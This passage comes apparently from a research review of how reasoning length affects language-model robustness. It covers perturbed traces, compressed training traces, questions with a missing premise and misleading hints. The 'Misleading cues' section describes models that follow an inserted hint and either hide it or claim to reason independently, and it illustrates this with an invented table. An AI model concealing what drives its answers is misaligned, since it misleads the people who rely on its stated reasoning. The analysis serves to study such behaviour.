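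Paraphrasing instead led the models to express less doubt. In undisturbed traces, 15.3% of sentences expressed doubt, compared with 6.8% in the paraphrased text. The models continued in the same confident style, expressing doubt in 7.6% of their sentences. Paraphrasing also lowered accuracy more consistently than any other change, although it was meant to preserve the content.

Von Recum and colleagues conclude that doubt is central to recovery, but their most direct test supports this only modestly. On the logic problems, they added "Wait" after each change. Recovery rose by 20.5 percentage points when the change was the start of unrelated reasoning early in the trace, but by at most 3.2 points for every other change. After a paraphrase, the gain was 3.0 points at the earliest position and 0.2 at the latest, so the missing doubt probably explains only part of the harm. But many models were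 already close to perfect, which left little room for improvement.

Recovery depends far more on the ability of the model that finishes the trace than on which model started it. When QwQ-32B took over traces from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, it recovered on 97.1% of problems. The smaller model recovered on 67.1% when it continued QwQ-32B's traces and 65.3% when it continued its own.

The paper also reports that paraphrasing shortened reasoning by about 60% for most models, but its detailed results show a reduction of that size for only three of the nine, and two wrote more than three times as much as before. The length counts also leave out inserted text. If that includes the whole paraphrased opening, paraphrasing would seem to shorten traces by about 50% on average even if the models continued exactly as before. The evidence that less doubt leads to shorter reasoning is therefore weak.

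None of these models had learned to be brief, so the experiment doesn't show that brevity prevents recovery. Brevity is still a concern because recovery takes tokens (eight of the nine models wrote 9% to 32% more after a wrong step) and because expressions of doubt tend to disappear when models stop early, as in Rodionov and colleagues' tests with irrelevant text.

### Skipped, fused and rewritten steps

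In *Fragile Thoughts*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) gave 13 models the first part of a GSM8K solution and had them finish it. They altered this opening in five ways and compared each type of alteration with a correct opening on 100 problems. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for three of the five types. The false claim is a remark that the problem's author believes a wrong equation.

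| Model | Arithmetic error | Skipped steps | False claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | −58 | −15 | −7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | −56 | 0 | −7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −35 | −3 | −17 |
| GPT-5.2 | −7 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Average of all 13 | −18.0 | −2.2 | −2.8 |

Skipped steps did little harm on average, but the models may still have needed them. The altered solution jumped from an early step to "Therefore, the answer is:", but a model could still write out the missing steps before answering. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in one of the paper's examples, while Ministral 3B guessed. A model with a strong tendency toward brevity might be less likely to restore them, but this experiment didn't include one.

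Arithmetic errors did much more harm than missing steps because some models used the wrong number in every later step. GPT-4o mini, for example, kept the false sum 42 + 14 = 54 and correctly halved it, which gave a wrong answer. Removing the checks that catch such errors may hurt small models more than removing a step they can restore.

A test of brevity itself has to shorten the reasoning that a model learns to write. Lyu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Compression Helps and When It Hurts*, did this by fine-tuning small models on traces from larger ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash first shortened the traces in one of four ways:

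1. It removed redundant words and kept every step.
2. It deleted or rephrased whole steps.
3. It fused several steps into a single statement.
4. It discarded the original structure and rewrote the solution in a fixed template.

On mathematics, each method in this list gave lower accuracy than the one above it, and the gap widened as compression got stronger. On GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro, fusing or rewriting the steps often worked as well as trimming words, and sometimes better. Lyu and colleagues suggest that a mathematical solution depends on exact intermediate results, while many explanations can support the same answer to a general question.

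Fusing steps also tended to produce shorter traces than trimming words did, so some of the loss on mathematics could come from the amount of compression. But the order agrees with the earlier experiment on string puzzles, where a shorter record of the steps did the most harm on the longest puzzles.

Lyu and colleagues also deleted individual tokens with three automatic methods. Two of them choose tokens according to how predictable they are or how uncertain the model is. With a 30% deletion target, both removed 30% of the mathematical symbols. The third, LLMLingua-2, removed only 15% of the symbols but 54% of common words such as "the". It preserved accuracy better under strong compression, but its advantage mostly disappeared when the researchers stopped the other two from deleting symbols. This is good evidence that much of the damage came from losing numbers and operators, not just words.

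When the three methods deleted whole steps instead, they gave similar accuracy. Lyu and colleagues' explanation is that all three keep the same essential steps, but their figures don't support this well. They measure overlap as the number of steps that two methods both keep, divided by the number that at least one keeps. If each method deletes a share d of the steps independently, the expected overlap is

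(1 − d)² / (1 − d²) = (1 − d) / (1 + d)

For deletions of 10%, 30% and 50%, chance alone would produce overlaps of 82%, 54% and 33%. The measured overlaps between LLMLingua-2 and the uncertainty method were close to these, at 75%, 53% and 36%. A simpler explanation is that long traces are so repetitive that a model can lose many different sets of steps without much harm.

That would also explain why methods that targeted expressions of doubt for removal did no better than methods that didn't. Such steps made up 30.2% of the long traces, but they don't seem to have been more expendable than the rest.

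### Missing premises

When a question lacks necessary information, longer reasoning often makes the response worse. In *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2025) removed one necessary number from each of 582 GSM8K questions. They counted how often models pointed out the gap and either declined to answer or asked for the missing information. The models are now old, but they include both models that reason at length and models that reason briefly.

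| Model | Tokens, complete question | Tokens, missing premise | Gap pointed out (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary models** | | | |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 246 | 219 | 44.0 |
| GPT-4o | 212 | 202 | 46.9 |
| **Reasoning models** | | | |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 519 | 2,302 | 24.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,226 | 3,246 | 16.5 |
| o3-mini | 384 | 1,516 | 23.7 |
| o1 | 348 | 838 | 55.7 |

The two 32-billion-parameter models are the fairest pair to compare because they share a base model. When a premise was missing, the long-reasoning model wrote about ten times as much and pointed out the gap 19 percentage points less often. But o1 did better than both ordinary models, so long reasoning doesn't always lead to this failure.

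The reasoning models usually detected that something was wrong. Doubts about whether the problem was solvable appeared in 95.5% of DeepSeek-R1's traces, on average at about the second step, but the model generally continued and gave an answer anyway. Fan and colleagues attribute this to reinforcement learning that does too little to discourage long outputs.

After fine-tuning on 50 of DeepSeek-R1's responses to unsolvable formulas, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave much longer answers on GSM8K and pointed out fewer missing premises. But DeepSeek-R1 had pointed out the problem in only 6% of such formulas, so the examples taught the model to answer unsolvable questions as well as to write at length.

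Later work suggests that the reward for a definite answer is the more important cause. In *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with several rewards and tested it on 274 problems with missing premises. Their own reward gives 1 for asking about the missing information, 0.6 for an answer that leaves it as a variable, and 0.3 for declining to answer. It gives −0.3 for stating an assumption and then answering, and −1 for silently inventing the information. They made about 30% of the training problems unsolvable.

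| Training | Missing-premise score | GSM8K (%) | AIME 2024 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 22.8 | 83.7 | 37.1 |
| Reward for correct answers only | 8.7 | 93.9 | 64.6 |
| Reward that includes "I don't know" | 48.7 | 88.0 | 63.3 |
| Reward for asking, conditioning or declining | 51.7 | 91.5 | 64.2 |

Training only on solvable problems made the model much better at mathematics and worse at handling missing information. Both rewards that accounted for unsolvable problems reversed that decline. The small advantage of Tong and colleagues' own reward is less convincing, because the test used the same categories of behaviour as the training. Tong and colleagues didn't vary or control reasoning length.

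Training with a length penalty normally still rewards a correct final answer, so this incentive would remain. That fits the mixed results for brief models: Zeng and colleagues found large losses on unanswerable questions both in a small model whose responses got shorter and in one whose responses got longer. Both short and long reasoners also failed to detect contradictory premises in competition problems. Isolating the effect of brevity would again require a control model with the same training but no length penalty.

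### Misleading cues

Inserted false claims rarely misled the stronger models in Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal's tests, and the long-reasoning models that von Recum and colleagues tested also recovered well from invented mathematical facts. In one of Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal's examples, Ministral 8B didn't adopt the false equation, but after reading the equation it reinterpreted the whole problem and got the wrong answer.

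These experiments didn't compare long-reasoning and short-reasoning versions of the same model. The nearest comparison is the earlier one with latent reasoning, in which irrelevant facts misled models that reasoned in internal vectors more easily than models that reasoned in words. That comparison doesn't show the effect of shortening reasoning that stays in words.

A model that reasons briefly may also follow a cue without mentioning it. To test for this, researchers commonly ask a multiple-choice question twice, adding a hint that points to a particular option the second time. When the model switches to that option, they check whether its trace mentions the hint. Experiments with length penalties on small models have produced conflicting results on whether brevity makes such mentions rarer.

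Part of the disagreement comes from what counts as an acknowledgement. In this invented example, a model and its brief version each switch to the hinted answer 100 times:

| What the trace does | Original | Brief version |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions the hint and relies on it openly | 20 | 30 |
| Mentions the hint but claims to reason independently | 60 | 20 |
| Doesn't mention the hint | 20 | 50 |

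In the brief version, mentions of the hint fall from 80 to 50 but acknowledgments of relying on it rise from 20 to 30, so whether the brief version seems more open depends on the measure. Neither measure includes how often the hint changes the answer. If the hint had changed the original version's answer on 10% of all questions and the brief version's on 20%, brevity would have made the model easier to mislead, whatever its traces disclosed.

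### Long reasoning in the wrong place

Models often use tokens where they do little good. Kang and colleagues found that models checked their answers more on easy benchmarks than on hard ones. Training on shorter traces doesn't reliably fix such habits. Lyu and colleagues found that models trained on shortened versions of short traces reduced their token use about as much as the training data suggested, while models trained on shortened versions of long traces stayed more verbose than their examples.

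Extra length can lower accuracy as well as waste tokens. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* compares several methods of controlling length and reports that accuracy on mathematics and code was highest at an intermediate length. However, the model's most common answer became more accurate as length increased, even where the accuracy of single answers levelled off or fell. This suggests that very long reasoning makes the model's answers less consistent.

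Some ways of teaching brevity shorten a model's reasoning in one subject but lengthen it in another. Cheng and colleagues trained models on mathematics using LC-R1 and two simpler methods, fine-tuning on shorter demonstrations and preference training, and compared the results. The table cells show accuracy in per cent, with average tokens in brackets. The excess drop compares each model's loss on GPQA Diamond with its loss on MATH-500.

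| Version | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | Excess drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B** | | | |
| Original | 92.6 (3,832) | 46.6 (6,508) | – |
| Fine-tuning | 90.2 (2,497) | 39.8 (8,217) | 4.4 |
| Preference training | 91.4 (2,277) | 37.2 (8,109) | 8.2 |
| LC-R1 | 90.4 (1,568) | 47.2 (4,604) | −2.8 |
| **DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B** | | | |
| Original | 83.7 (4,869) | 34.5 (8,516) | – |
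| Fine-tuning | 81.4 (3,045) | 22.4 (10,217) | 9.8 |
| Preference training | 79.0 (2,749) | 19.8 (9,438) | 10.0 |
| LC-R1 | 82.5 (2,233) | 33.6 (4,489) | −0.3 |

Fine-tuning and preference training shortened mathematics answers by 35% to 44% but lengthened science answers by 11% to 26%, and accuracy on science fell sharply. The two small models scored below 25%, the score expected from guessing on a four-option test. The scoring program probably found no answer in many of their responses, perhaps because the models got stuck repeating text or ran out of tokens.

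LC-R1 shortened answers in both subjects and lost almost no accuracy on science. In Hong and colleagues' tests, another form of preference training also more than halved the 7B model's tokens on GPQA Diamond without lowering its accuracy. The losses in the table therefore seem to come from the particular training methods rather than from shorter answers, since the models that lost the most on science wrote more there.
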